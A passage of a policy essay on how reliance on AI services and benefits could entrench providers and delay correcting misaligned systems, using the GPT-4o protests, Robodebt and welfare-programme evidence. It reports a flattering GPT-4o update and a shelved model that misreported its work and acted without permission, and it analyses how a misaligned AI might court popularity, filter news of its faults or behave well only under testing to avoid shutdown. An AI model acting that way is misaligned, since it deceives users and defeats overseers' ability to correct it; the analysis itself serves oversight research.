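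A government that relies on a company's model also has reason to demand influence over the model's rules and releases, and may prefer a supplier that accepts those demands. A company could then keep its contracts by giving up some of its independence, which would entrench the company and strengthen the government.

### Use without approval

Widespread use of AI hasn't made the industry popular. A poll cited in The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Verasight survey of 1,700 adults, in which 69% of American employees supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund.

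People who use ChatGPT every day can still support the transfer, because they don't expect to lose ChatGPT as a result. Their views might change if companies warned that the law would raise prices or delay new models. Winning support in a survey is also easier than winning a vote in Congress, where Sanders's bill has not passed.

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry's data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

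These results count against the idea that useful products automatically buy tolerance. But neighbours who vote down a data centre don't lose access to AI, because the company can usually build elsewhere and still serve them. If it were built, they would bear the noise and pollution, while users everywhere would benefit. Users would give up more under a national limit on computing power, which could make their assistants slower or more expensive.

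The polls and ballots provide less evidence about the share offers, because Verasight's survey came out in July, before Anthropic and Musk made their promises, and no child had received a share from Musk by the November vote. Several investors told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a publicity stunt. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a post on the blog Werd.io, argues that 5% would be far too little to cover the damage if AI develops as promised. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) connects Anthropic's offer to increasingly negative public reactions to AI.

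The offers may even draw more attention to the companies' wealth and power. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that businesses do best politically when voters aren't paying attention. Giving shares to 70 million children is very public, and some of their parents may ask why Musk got to choose the amount and keep the voting rights.

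## How dependence could block the correction of a misaligned system

People often defend a benefit even when they feel no loyalty to its provider, and AI companies can rally their users against new rules. The same reluctance to lose a service could keep an AI system running after someone has discovered that it is misaligned.

### When people would support a suspension

Suppose researchers report that a popular AI assistant may be seriously misaligned, and the government proposes to suspend it. A user who considers only her own interests would support the suspension if

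*p* × *L* > *S*

where *p* is the probability that the assistant is seriously misaligned, *L* is the loss this would cause her, and *S* is what she would lose without the service. *S* measures her dependence, so it already allows for any substitutes. She supports the suspension once *p* is greater than *S* divided by *L*.

If *L* is 200 and the service is worth 10 to her, the threshold is 5%. If she comes to rely on the assistant for her work, her medicines and her benefit claims, the service may be worth 80, and the threshold rises to 40%. She would then tolerate a 39% chance of serious misalignment, although the assistant is no safer than before.

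Her threshold can stay above her suspicion even as evidence accumulates. Suppose her suspicion starts at 3% and grows by 5 percentage points a year as researchers find more faults. If the value of the service starts at 10 and grows by 10 a year, her threshold also rises by 5 points a year, from 5% to 10% to 15%, so her suspicion never reaches it. After one year her suspicion is 8%, which would have been enough to persuade her at the start, when the threshold was 5%, but is below the new threshold of 10%.

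Dependence matters less when the possible harm is enormous. If that harm, *L*, is 10,000, the threshold for suspending even a service worth 80 is only 0.8%. People who disagree about suspending such a system probably disagree about how likely or how bad the harm is, not how much they would miss the service.

A temporary pause is also easier to support than a permanent shutdown. Suppose the value of 80 is spread evenly over ten years, so she would lose 8 during a one-year pause, and investigators could use that year to find out whether the assistant is misaligned. Keeping it running is worth 80 − 200*p* to her. Pausing it, and restarting it only if it is sound, is worth 72 × (1 − *p*). The pause is better once *p* is above about 6%, compared with 40% for a permanent shutdown. If the investigators would detect only half of misaligned systems, the threshold for a pause rises to 12.5%. These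 thresholds apply only if she believes that the service will come back.

The calculation also changes if the harm falls on a few people. An average loss of 200 could mean that 2% of users lose 10,000 each and the others lose nothing. Every user still faces an expected loss of 200 if nobody knows who will be harmed, but if everyone knows, the other 98% have no selfish reason to support a suspension, even when the fault is certain. The 2% then have to rely on other people's sympathy or on the courts.

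Users may also learn about the system's faults through the system itself. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that her assistant is misaligned, then hears of no serious fault for a year. If she would have had a 90% chance of hearing about one were it misaligned, she should lower her estimate to about 2%. But if the assistant selects her news and would have let through only one such report in ten, she should lower it only to about 18%. If she doesn't know about the filtering, she will still lower it to about 2%, below even the 5% threshold.

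*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that select and summarise documents for officials with intermediaries at the courts of imperial China. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others, which let them influence what the emperor treated as urgent without forging anything.

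### The GPT-4o episodes

The best-known case of users defending an AI model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. OpenAI later reversed some changes to the model but went through with others, including its final removal from ChatGPT.

In April 2025 an update made the model much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage flattery, so this was a mild form of misalignment. One likely cause was that OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and people tend to reward agreement.

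Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The company launched the new version based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

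The wider public liked the update less than the test group had. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts users' complaints that the model had become obsequious. The update's popularity in a small trial helped the fault reach the public but didn't prevent its correction. The correction was easy because people had used the update for only a few days and got back a version they already knew.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

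The August replacement was mainly a product upgrade, although OpenAI also said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. The reversal therefore shows that users can get back a model they like, but it is weaker evidence that they could get back one the company had withdrawn as dangerous.

OpenAI also limited GPT-4o while keeping it available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

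OpenAI finally announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because people who didn't pay could not choose it. It could also represent 500,000 people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million a week in April 2025.

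Users protested again, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o. Some business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By then, OpenAI had made newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone, so people had a better substitute.

The August protest had delayed the retirement by about six months. Whether the delay did any harm depends on how bad GPT-4o was. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it "an insufficiently aligned model", but this was one person's opinion.

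### Who protested, and what they missed

Posts on X, formerly Twitter, are the main evidence about the protesters. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model. About 27% expressed attachment, often by calling the model a friend or mourning it, and 6% expressed both.

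Attachment to a particular model makes *S* harder to reduce. Someone who needs help with marketing copy can learn to use GPT-5, which was available in the same app. But one user had named GPT-4o Rui and insisted that without that model it was no longer him. A fallback service that performs all the same tasks would not replace Rui for that user.

The way OpenAI removed the model also seems to have mattered. Lai found demands about users' rights in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The 52% figure is imprecise because only 31 posts used such strong language. The difference may also just reflect that angry people tend both to use such words and to make demands about rights.

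*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and coded the 57,419 that were clear enough to interpret. About 40% of the coded posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2% of all coded posts were mainly about finding another model or service.

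Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to the model, and 46% asked the company to explain itself or take responsibility. In addition, 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including safety measures and the switching of sensitive conversations to another model. These objections are the most direct evidence that users resist corrections short of removal, though some users may only have thought the changes made the model worse.

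Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to code the posts. The exact percentages are provisional because checks of its accuracy were still under way, and the published checks covered only the reasons people gave, in a sample of 200 posts.

Posting peaked around the February retirement, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice. The notice may have made the decision seem fairer, but it didn't prevent protest and may even have given people time to organise.

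The protesters were a small, self-selected group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Wu's sample amounts to about one account for every 80,000 of the weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to use the hashtag. The studies help explain why committed users objected, but they can't measure how common such attachment was.

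Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that attachment can quickly reduce the time available for correcting a model. In a sample of 150 posts from the first two days after the August change, Naito found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. This suggests that a company could meet much more resistance in some countries than in others, though the sample is small and almost entirely from X. The February retirement shows that a company can get another chance to remove a model once most people have moved on.

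Users may not have been able to see what was wrong with GPT-4o. Many complained that newer models lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o and two later models the same scripted messages from people in distress and scoring 2,100 replies. Empathy scores were practically identical, at 8.7 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.8 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis but worse at avoiding risky advice.

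The difference was largest in a conversation with a child about self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the danger in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Someone who used GPT-4o for encouragement at work would never have encountered this weakness. She could truthfully say that she had always found the model kind, and oppose a replacement that would have been safer for a suicidal teenager.

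Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with their own automated product, which may have missed what users meant by empathy. They also tested a small GPT-5 model, not the one that replaced GPT-4o for most subscribers. But the study gives a plausible example of a fault that harms a few people while most users are content.

### Stopping a model before its release

It is easier to stop a model that nobody uses yet. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used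 outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. No customer had built a business around the model or given it a nickname. Users lost a possible improvement but could keep the models they had, so OpenAI bore almost all the loss from the decision.

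Testing before release isn't enough if the company gives more weight to what users like. OpenAI also tested its flattering update of April 2025, and launched it because users in the trial approved. Afterwards it promised to let problems such as deception block a launch even when users liked the model. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise, but one case can't show that the promise caused it.

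Some faults will still appear only after release. Testers can't try everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask, and a system that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. Zeff also describes the cancellation as rare. A company that expects to lose customers to a rival may lower its standard for release next time.

### Who forced governments to correct their systems

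Two scandals show that governments can be slow to correct automated systems, even ones the public has no reason to like. Both systems were much simpler than a modern AI assistant.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began operating at full scale in 2016, looked for welfare overpayments by checking the income recipients had reported against their tax records. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was claiming. The government then expected her to prove that she owed nothing.

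Recipients, journalists and welfare groups were protesting loudly by early 2017. That year a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid service. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

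The court case did more to stop Robodebt than the royal commission that Niu emphasises. The commission began in 2022, more than two years after the government had abandoned the method, and established how officials and ministers had let the scheme continue.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, often because of small paperwork errors. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to help select claims for checking, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

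In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families. A lawyer for some of the parents, a few members of parliament and several journalists kept investigating. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority's conduct in December 2020. The government resigned the following month, more than three years after the ombudsman's report and more than seven years after the risk model was introduced.

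In both countries, most of the pressure came from outside the agency that ran the system. The people it harmed could not easily stop it alone, since many depended on the same agency for their income and couldn't afford a lawyer. Most voters were not affected. Australia's governing coalition won re-election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running, and the Dutch prime minister's party came first in an election two months after his government resigned. Voters had many other things to consider, but they did not vote either government out.

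These cases are poor evidence that dependence blocks correction, because hardly anyone would have missed either system. Harsh laws and stubborn officials also did much of the damage. But if correcting Robodebt took three years when the victims had no organised opponents, correcting a more popular system might take longer if millions of satisfied users feared losing a service they relied on.

### Why few reported failures may not mean safety

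People can correct only the faults they know about. Niu argues that governments with advanced digital services may absorb failures internally, so fewer become public. A smooth online process can turn each mistake into a private dispute between one claimant and an office, even if thousands of others have the same problem.

To look for such a pattern, Niu compared ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu measured the quality of each country's online public services with a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1, and used the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures, to see whether a country had at least one incident in a given year. When a country's index score rose by 0.1, the estimated chance of a recorded incident the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

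The result is based on only 80 observations and is statistically weak. A different method gave a somewhat clearer result, but it could use only six of the countries. The index also measures online services in general rather than government use of AI, and the database includes failures by private companies.

More importantly, the data can't show whether a government prevents failures or hides or overlooks them. Niu acknowledges this and cites Robodebt and the Dutch scandal as cases in which harm built up for years in highly digital states. Both examples are fair, but both failures eventually became public. An agency that quietly fixed its software after the first complaint would look the same in the database as one that buried the complaint.

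A clean record is therefore a poor reason to trust a system unless outsiders can check it. Niu suggests that AI systems used for important decisions should log the documents they retrieved but left out, so that a reviewer can see whether the systems regularly omit evidence on one side. The reviewer could then look for faults without waiting for a scandal.

### Popularity as protection

GPT-4o became popular, and no one has shown that it was trying to protect itself. OpenAI trained it partly on users' approval and released the versions that did well in trials. A process like this favours models that people like and can also favour models that people will defend, even if no model has a goal of surviving.

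A misaligned system might instead seek popularity because it makes a shutdown less likely. Some writers on AI risk expect a capable system to make sure that switching it off would always cause clear harm to somebody, while the evidence against it stayed ambiguous. Support from one political party, an important industry or a foreign government might be enough to prevent a united response.

Others doubt that a system powerful enough to take control would spend years being helpful first. That objection holds for a system with overwhelming power, but a weaker one might have no better option than to be useful and wait. Being useful would also take little extra effort, since its developers built it for that.

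A well-aligned system and a misaligned one may look the same to their users. If a misaligned system would also serve people well in order to stay in use, a year of excellent service is almost no evidence of a system's aims. People may still become more dependent on the system during that year, and they would then need a stronger reason to suspend it.

Researchers could tell a system in some tests that its developer plans to replace it, and in others that it will stay, then compare what it says to users about rivals, safety rules and the developer. If it flatters users more or encourages them to complain only when it faces replacement, that would suggest it is seeking protection. The Keep4o studies didn't examine what GPT-4o had told the protesters about its own retirement, so they don't show whether it sought protection.

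If a system is merely popular, its developer may be able to satisfy users with a warmer replacement and a longer transition. But a long transition gives a system that is actively recruiting defenders more time to recruit them.

### Whether people may choose the risk

Some people think the public could reasonably accept an imperfectly aligned AI system. They argue that perfect alignment is probably impossible and that waiting for it does harm, for example by leaving people sick with diseases that AI might have helped to cure. On this view, people already accept the risks of cars and surgery because the benefits are large, and they could knowingly give up some control over the future for the same reason. If the change went too fast for them, they could vote to slow it down.

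This argument has some merit. A woman who depends on an assistant to manage her illness has good reason to demand strong evidence before giving it up. The 40% threshold may accurately reflect what she would lose. Officials who ignored her because they considered her dependent would be dismissing a real loss.

Critics reply that people wouldn't have to give up AI to avoid a system that takes some of their control, because developers could train a competing system that takes less. Supporters of the trade answer that competition would reduce the problem but not end it, because the competing systems would be imperfect too.

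Much then depends on whether the loss of control happens once or continues. If people gave up 10% of their influence once, many might consider it a fair exchange for great wealth and better health. If they lost 2% of what remained every year, they would have only half left after about 34 years. Each year's loss would seem small, and people might never face a decision that looked important enough to oppose.

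Their consent would also have to be informed. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o after its restoration could cancel at any time, and they could have read OpenAI's account of the update that made the model flatter users. But they had no easy way to know how the model handled a suicidal child. If a system filtered news about its own faults, people would know even less about what they were accepting.

Consent means less if people can't withdraw it. Suppose voters let AI systems run a country's tax and welfare offices for ten years, and the staff who knew how to do the work retire. If the voters then learned that the systems were misaligned, they couldn't switch them off without stopping pension payments. Their earlier choice may have been reasonable given what they knew, but it would now bind them in circumstances they hadn't agreed to. It would also bind people who voted against it or were too young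 to vote.

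## Ways to provide AI services without gaining a hold on recipients

The most direct safeguard against political conditions on a benefit is a law that gives it to everyone who meets published criteria. In the protest model, such a law lowers *q*, the chance that a protester loses the benefit, and it removes the kind of discretion that Dibao committees have. Mexico's cash programme Progresa, which later governments renamed Oportunidades and then Prospera, is a well-studied example.

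### What Mexico's rules achieved

Progresa chose households by formula but still needed someone local to announce payment dates and find rooms for meetings. From about 1999, a municipal liaison officer chosen by the mayor did much of this work. The officer was well placed to hint that a family might lose its payments if it voted for another party. From 2004, federal rules barred liaison officers from claiming credit for the programme, calling unauthorised meetings or choosing the recipients' representatives. Later rules barred party representatives and serving councillors from the job.

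The government dropped the officers in 2008, along with the rules on their conduct, and restored both in 2010. *Voter coercion and pro-poor redistribution in rural Mexico* (Filipovich, Niño-Zarazúa and Santillán Hernández, 2021) uses these changes to look for pressure on voters. It compares parties that barely won the mayor's office with parties that barely lost, and measures how much holding office helped at the next election. Relative to places without the programme, dropping the officers raised the incumbent party's vote share by about 10.5% in places with it, and restoring them lowered that share by 6.4%. The paper concludes that mayors could pressure recipients more freely when no rules governed the contact.

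This evidence is indirect, because the study measured votes, not threats. The pattern appeared only for mayors from the PAN, which also ran the national government. A recession and extra payments came in the same years, but the payments continued after 2010, so they can't explain why the effect reversed.

Other studies disagree about how well the safeguards worked. Bauer, in *Redistributive Programs’ Implementation*, reports that local politicians gained important electoral rewards despite the safeguards, and Takahashi (2008) argues that politics influenced where the money went in 2000. Imai and colleagues, however, found no gain for the national incumbents. The rules probably reduced manipulation without ending it.

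They also restrained local officials better than they restrained the president. De La O argues in *Crafting Policies to End Poverty in Latin America* that how long such programmes survive depends partly on whether presidents limit their own discretion. Progresa lasted through three changes of president. Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018, and within three months his government announced that it would end the programme, which supported 7 million households, nearly a quarter of the population.

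Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl (2024), in *Rolling Back Progresa*, studied what happened after the programme ended. The government replaced it with scholarships and had spent about as much in total by the end of the year, but many families seem to have received nothing for months. Households in the poorer half of localities got less than half of what they had received before. School enrolment among boys aged 15 to 17 fell by about 12 percentage points in places where every household had been in the programme, relative to places where none had.

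Recipients protested in the spring of 2019, but the government didn't restore Prospera. A benefit can therefore be popular, old and governed by clear rules, and still be easier to remove than Egypt's bread subsidy. The replacement scholarships may have reduced opposition to Prospera's removal. In 2020 the same government wrote pensions and scholarships into the constitution, which makes them harder for a successor to cancel.

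### Wrongful exclusion in India

A programme that follows strict rules has to establish who is entitled, and it can shut people out by mistake. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the government introduced biometric smartcards, which identify people by features such as fingerprints, for work payments and pensions. It did so in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Building State Capacity*, found that less money went missing and recipients overwhelmingly preferred the new system. The value of the time it saved workers was alone enough to cover its cost.

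The results were worse in Jharkhand, where the state made people prove their identity through Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system, to collect subsidised food. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point, according to *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan et al., 2025). The state had also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghost" recipients. The Wire reports that close to 88% of the cancelled cards in a sample survey belonged to genuine households.

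In an earlier version of the study, Muralidharan and colleagues blamed the harm mainly on how officials managed the transition. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, called their summary misleading and described the outcome as "pain without gain". Both states used biometric checks, so the technology alone doesn't explain why one reform went so much better. In a later review, Muralidharan and colleagues advise governments to include safeguards against exclusion, such as a way to collect benefits when the electronic check fails.

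A government could hide political removals among mass cancellations. Jharkhand said it had removed close to 300,000 pensioners and refused to publish the list, according to The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable*. There is no sign that the state removed people for their politics, but 300 critics would have made up only one name in a thousand. Publishing such a list would expose poor people's private affairs, so it may be better to have an independent auditor check it and to tell each person why her payment will stop.

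### Appeals and separate records

An appeal protects people best if their payments continue until someone has heard the case. Otherwise an official can punish a critic by stopping her money and taking a year to admit the mistake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that states must offer a hearing before they end a person's welfare payments, but in 1976 it declined to extend the rule to disability benefits. This protection is expensive because the state also keeps paying people who are no longer entitled to the money. If nine in ten cut-offs are justified and hearings take two months, then for every ten cases the state makes 18 monthly payments it didn't owe and two it did.

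Since 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring, including scores that lead to bad treatment in a part of life unrelated to the behavior scored. An agency that used a score to cut a family's benefits because the family had joined a march would probably break this rule.

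The AI Act also requires that a human be able to override or stop software that decides who gets essential public benefits. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, and the European Parliament and member governments backed a delay, so claimants may not have this protection until then. The requirement would mostly not cover an assistant that only gives advice.

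An appeal may also help only the person who wins it. A tribunal member ruled against Robodebt's method in 2017, but the Australian government kept using it against other people. And a user can't appeal if nobody has formally refused her anything, as when an assistant answers a critic slowly or vaguely.

Keeping benefit records apart from police and party data makes it harder to single out critics. The main evidence is the harm done in Venezuela, where the Maisanta database let officials see petition signatures and programme records together. Separation also keeps fraud investigators from freely matching files, and it conflicts with India's approach to corruption, which uses a single identity number that makes files easy to join.

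Austria reduces this conflict by giving each person a different identifier in each area of government, so one agency can't simply look up another's records. A government could still order the office that creates the identifiers to match them, or pass a national security exemption.

### Making a service easy to leave or switch off

In the earlier example, a protester's dependence on the state's assistant was only 20, because a commercial rival was almost as good. If moving her records and teaching the rival about her affairs took effort she valued at 30, her dependence would rise to 50. Letting her take her records with her would remove much of that effort.

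European law gives people a right to move their data between companies, but the right doesn't apply when an authority processes data to carry out a public task, so it is weakest where the state provides the service. Government agencies are better protected as customers of cloud companies. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires these companies to let customers switch providers, normally with no more than two months' notice and a 30-day transition.

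Having several suppliers doesn't help if they must all obey the same law, as in China, or if their assistants run on the same faulty model. A government could require suppliers to use models from different developers, as South Korea partly does, but it would lose some of the savings from buying one system in bulk.

Banks offer a model for leaving a supplier in an orderly way. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that rely on technology suppliers for critical functions to plan how they would leave those suppliers without disrupting service to customers. Firms must document and test these plans and identify alternatives. The law doesn't cover welfare offices, although a claimant may suffer more than a bank customer if a system fails. The plans also have limits. A bank can satisfy an inspector by naming the same replacement supplier as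 every other bank, and there is little evidence yet of how well the plans work in a real emergency.

A public office can also continue to offer help without AI. In the earlier example of a suspension, a user who valued an assistant at 80 and faced a possible loss of 200 would tolerate up to a 40% chance that it was seriously misaligned. If a telephone line and a local office could provide 60 of that 80, she would tolerate only a 10% chance.

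Suppose a claim costs $1 to process with AI and $20 with an official. Keeping an office where officials process a tenth of claims would raise the average cost to $2.90, still far below $20. If the AI had to stop, those officials would face ten times their usual work, but they could cope for a while by paying everyone what they received last month and correcting errors later. A provider could gradually remove this safeguard by shortening the office's opening hours until hardly anyone used it, then closing it for lack of demand.

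An agency could test its fallback by running without its AI system for one day every three months, which would lose about 1% of the system's working days. The agency would learn which tasks nobody remembers how to do, and the public would be readier to accept a pause after seeing that a suspended service comes back. An outside body should choose the dates, because a provider that wanted a test to go badly could schedule it for the busiest day of the year.

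### Cash, computing power, shares and services

People who depend on the provider for everything they live on are still weak, even with a safeguard against punishment. Some benefits are harder to take back than others.

| Benefit | Who can withdraw it | What people keep afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cash | The government, from everyone or from one person | Money they have saved |
| Credits for using AI | The company that runs the data centre, or the state that pays it | Work they have already done |
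| A home computer with a downloaded model | Nobody remotely, though police can seize it | The machine, unless police take it |
| Non-transferable rights in a public fund | The legislature or the fund's managers | Past dividends |
| Shares that people own outright | The state, by expropriation, though controlling owners can also stop dividends | Money from shares they have sold |
| Schools and hospitals | The government, often for a whole area | Their education and better health |

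Education is unusual among public services because no government can take it back once someone has it. Sultan Said of Oman seems to have understood this when he refused to build schools.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares paying people an income with *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital such as computers and robots. An income funded by taxing capital could spread money just as widely, but a small group would still own the machines and have reason to lobby for smaller payments. Universal basic capital is the only policy the paper surveys that changes who owns capital.

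However, they say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, or ownership would become concentrated again. This makes the rights less like the farmland that South Korea redistributed and more like an entry in a government database. A family that could sell its rights would be safer from the state but might sell them in a bad year and have nothing left. One compromise would be to let people sell only a small part of their rights each year.

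### Whether an unconditional income lets people refuse

Supporters of basic income argue that it would give people more power. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which more than 1,000 people have signed, calls for a permanent, unconditional income from the gains of AI. It argues that people who can live without a particular job can refuse bad pay or unsafe conditions, and that people in abusive situations can leave.

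A warehouse worker who earns 2,000 a month and has no savings is left with nothing if she quits. If she also receives an unconditional 1,200 a month, quitting leaves her with 1,200, so her employer has to offer better conditions to keep her.

Critics of basic income reply that the state could gain the power that employers lose. Blaze Media's *Universal basic income is a dangerous delusion*, an opinion column in a conservative outlet, predicts a nation of passive recipients subject to the people who control the payments. *The UBI dystopia*, a forum post, cites Australian welfare as a warning. It describes debit cards meant to stop recipients from withdrawing cash or buying alcohol, and rules that let junior staff at private job agencies cut off payments without a hearing. Those payments always had conditions, so they are weak evidence about an unconditional income, but they do show what controls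 a state can add to a payment system.

The two arguments are compatible, since an income can protect someone from her employer while exposing her to pressure from the state. The danger grows with the size of the payment. A 5% chance of losing an income worth 1,000 is an expected loss of 50, compared with 36 for a 30% chance of losing an assistant worth 120. A basic income that people live on therefore needs stronger legal protection than a free chatbot.

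A recipient's power to refuse also depends on someone wanting her work. If a robot can replace her at once, her employer loses nothing when she walks out. She would still have time to organise and the means to leave a violent partner, but she couldn't win much by going on strike.

Existing trials of basic income can't settle the question. Growiec and colleagues report that the trials have generally improved well-being and had small effects on how much people work, but no country has made a basic income permanent. People in a research trial also have little reason to fear that the researchers will punish them for protesting.

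### Token taxes

A government that promises everyone an income has to fund it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes studying a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies already charge for them. At a 10% rate, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply to final consumers but not to businesses that use AI to make something else.

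The main attraction is that the country where the customer lives would collect the money, even if the data centre was abroad. A country that imported all its AI could then recover some of the revenue it lost as jobs disappeared. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens against their own records. If that failed, the government could charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors could inspect the model.

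Irwin and colleagues admit nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two checks. Companies can under-report tokens or hide the ones a model uses for reasoning, and a business can avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on its own machines. The United States could also threaten tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest countries act together.

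Growiec and colleagues doubt that the tax would reduce inequality for long. In their model, AI software needs hardware to do anything, so once software becomes abundant, the owners of scarce hardware receive nearly all the income. If AI services earned 20% of national income, a 10% tax on them would raise 2% of national income, but if their share fell to 1%, the tax would raise only 0.1%. A tax on computers and robots would keep raising substantial revenue, as would tradable permits to build them, with the proceeds going to citizens, though ownership would remain concentrated.

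A token tax alone doesn't loosen anyone's hold on recipients. It gives the state revenue that doesn't come from people's work, which is what worries rentier-state theorists. It could also discourage suspending a popular model to correct it. If the tax funded everyone's income, the suspension would leave less money for those payments unless users switched to another taxed model. A reserve covering several months of payments would ease this problem.

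### Spreading control of AI

The Intelligence Curse favours keeping people economically useful and spreading AI itself. It proposes defences against disasters such as engineered pandemics, partly because a disaster would give governments a reason to centralise control of AI. It also recommends tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, cheap open models, and computers powerful enough to run AI at home. Each person would have an AI aligned to her own wishes and would earn income from its work.

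These measures would address the source of dependence, since a provider can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's machine. The proposal would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Its backstop would be a public wealth fund that must pay citizens a set share, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

The plan depends on how long human work stays valuable. Its estimate, based on figures from METR, which tests AI systems, was that AI would take almost seven years to handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Breakthroughs were considered very likely to bring that date forward, which would leave people less time to acquire a stake in the AI economy.

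*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a forum discussion, raises further objections to giving everyone a loyal AI. Governments and companies would have AI too, probably more of it and better. A central system that supplied the personal models would be an obvious target, because a government could require every model to put the law first, and could then rewrite the law. A person with no money and no job would have little for her AI to bargain with. Another participant answers that those in power are rivals, so some would defend the system against others. That is plausible in a country with real political competition, but much less plausible under a dictator.

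Spreading powerful models also makes them harder to correct. A company can retire a faulty model from its own service, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of evidence that they reduce a provider's hold, starting with the strongest. The order is a judgement, and the evidence is limited from the third row down.

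| Safeguard | Best evidence | Does it need independent courts or elections? |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules and legal entitlement | Mexican elections before and after rule changes | Yes, to restrain the national government |
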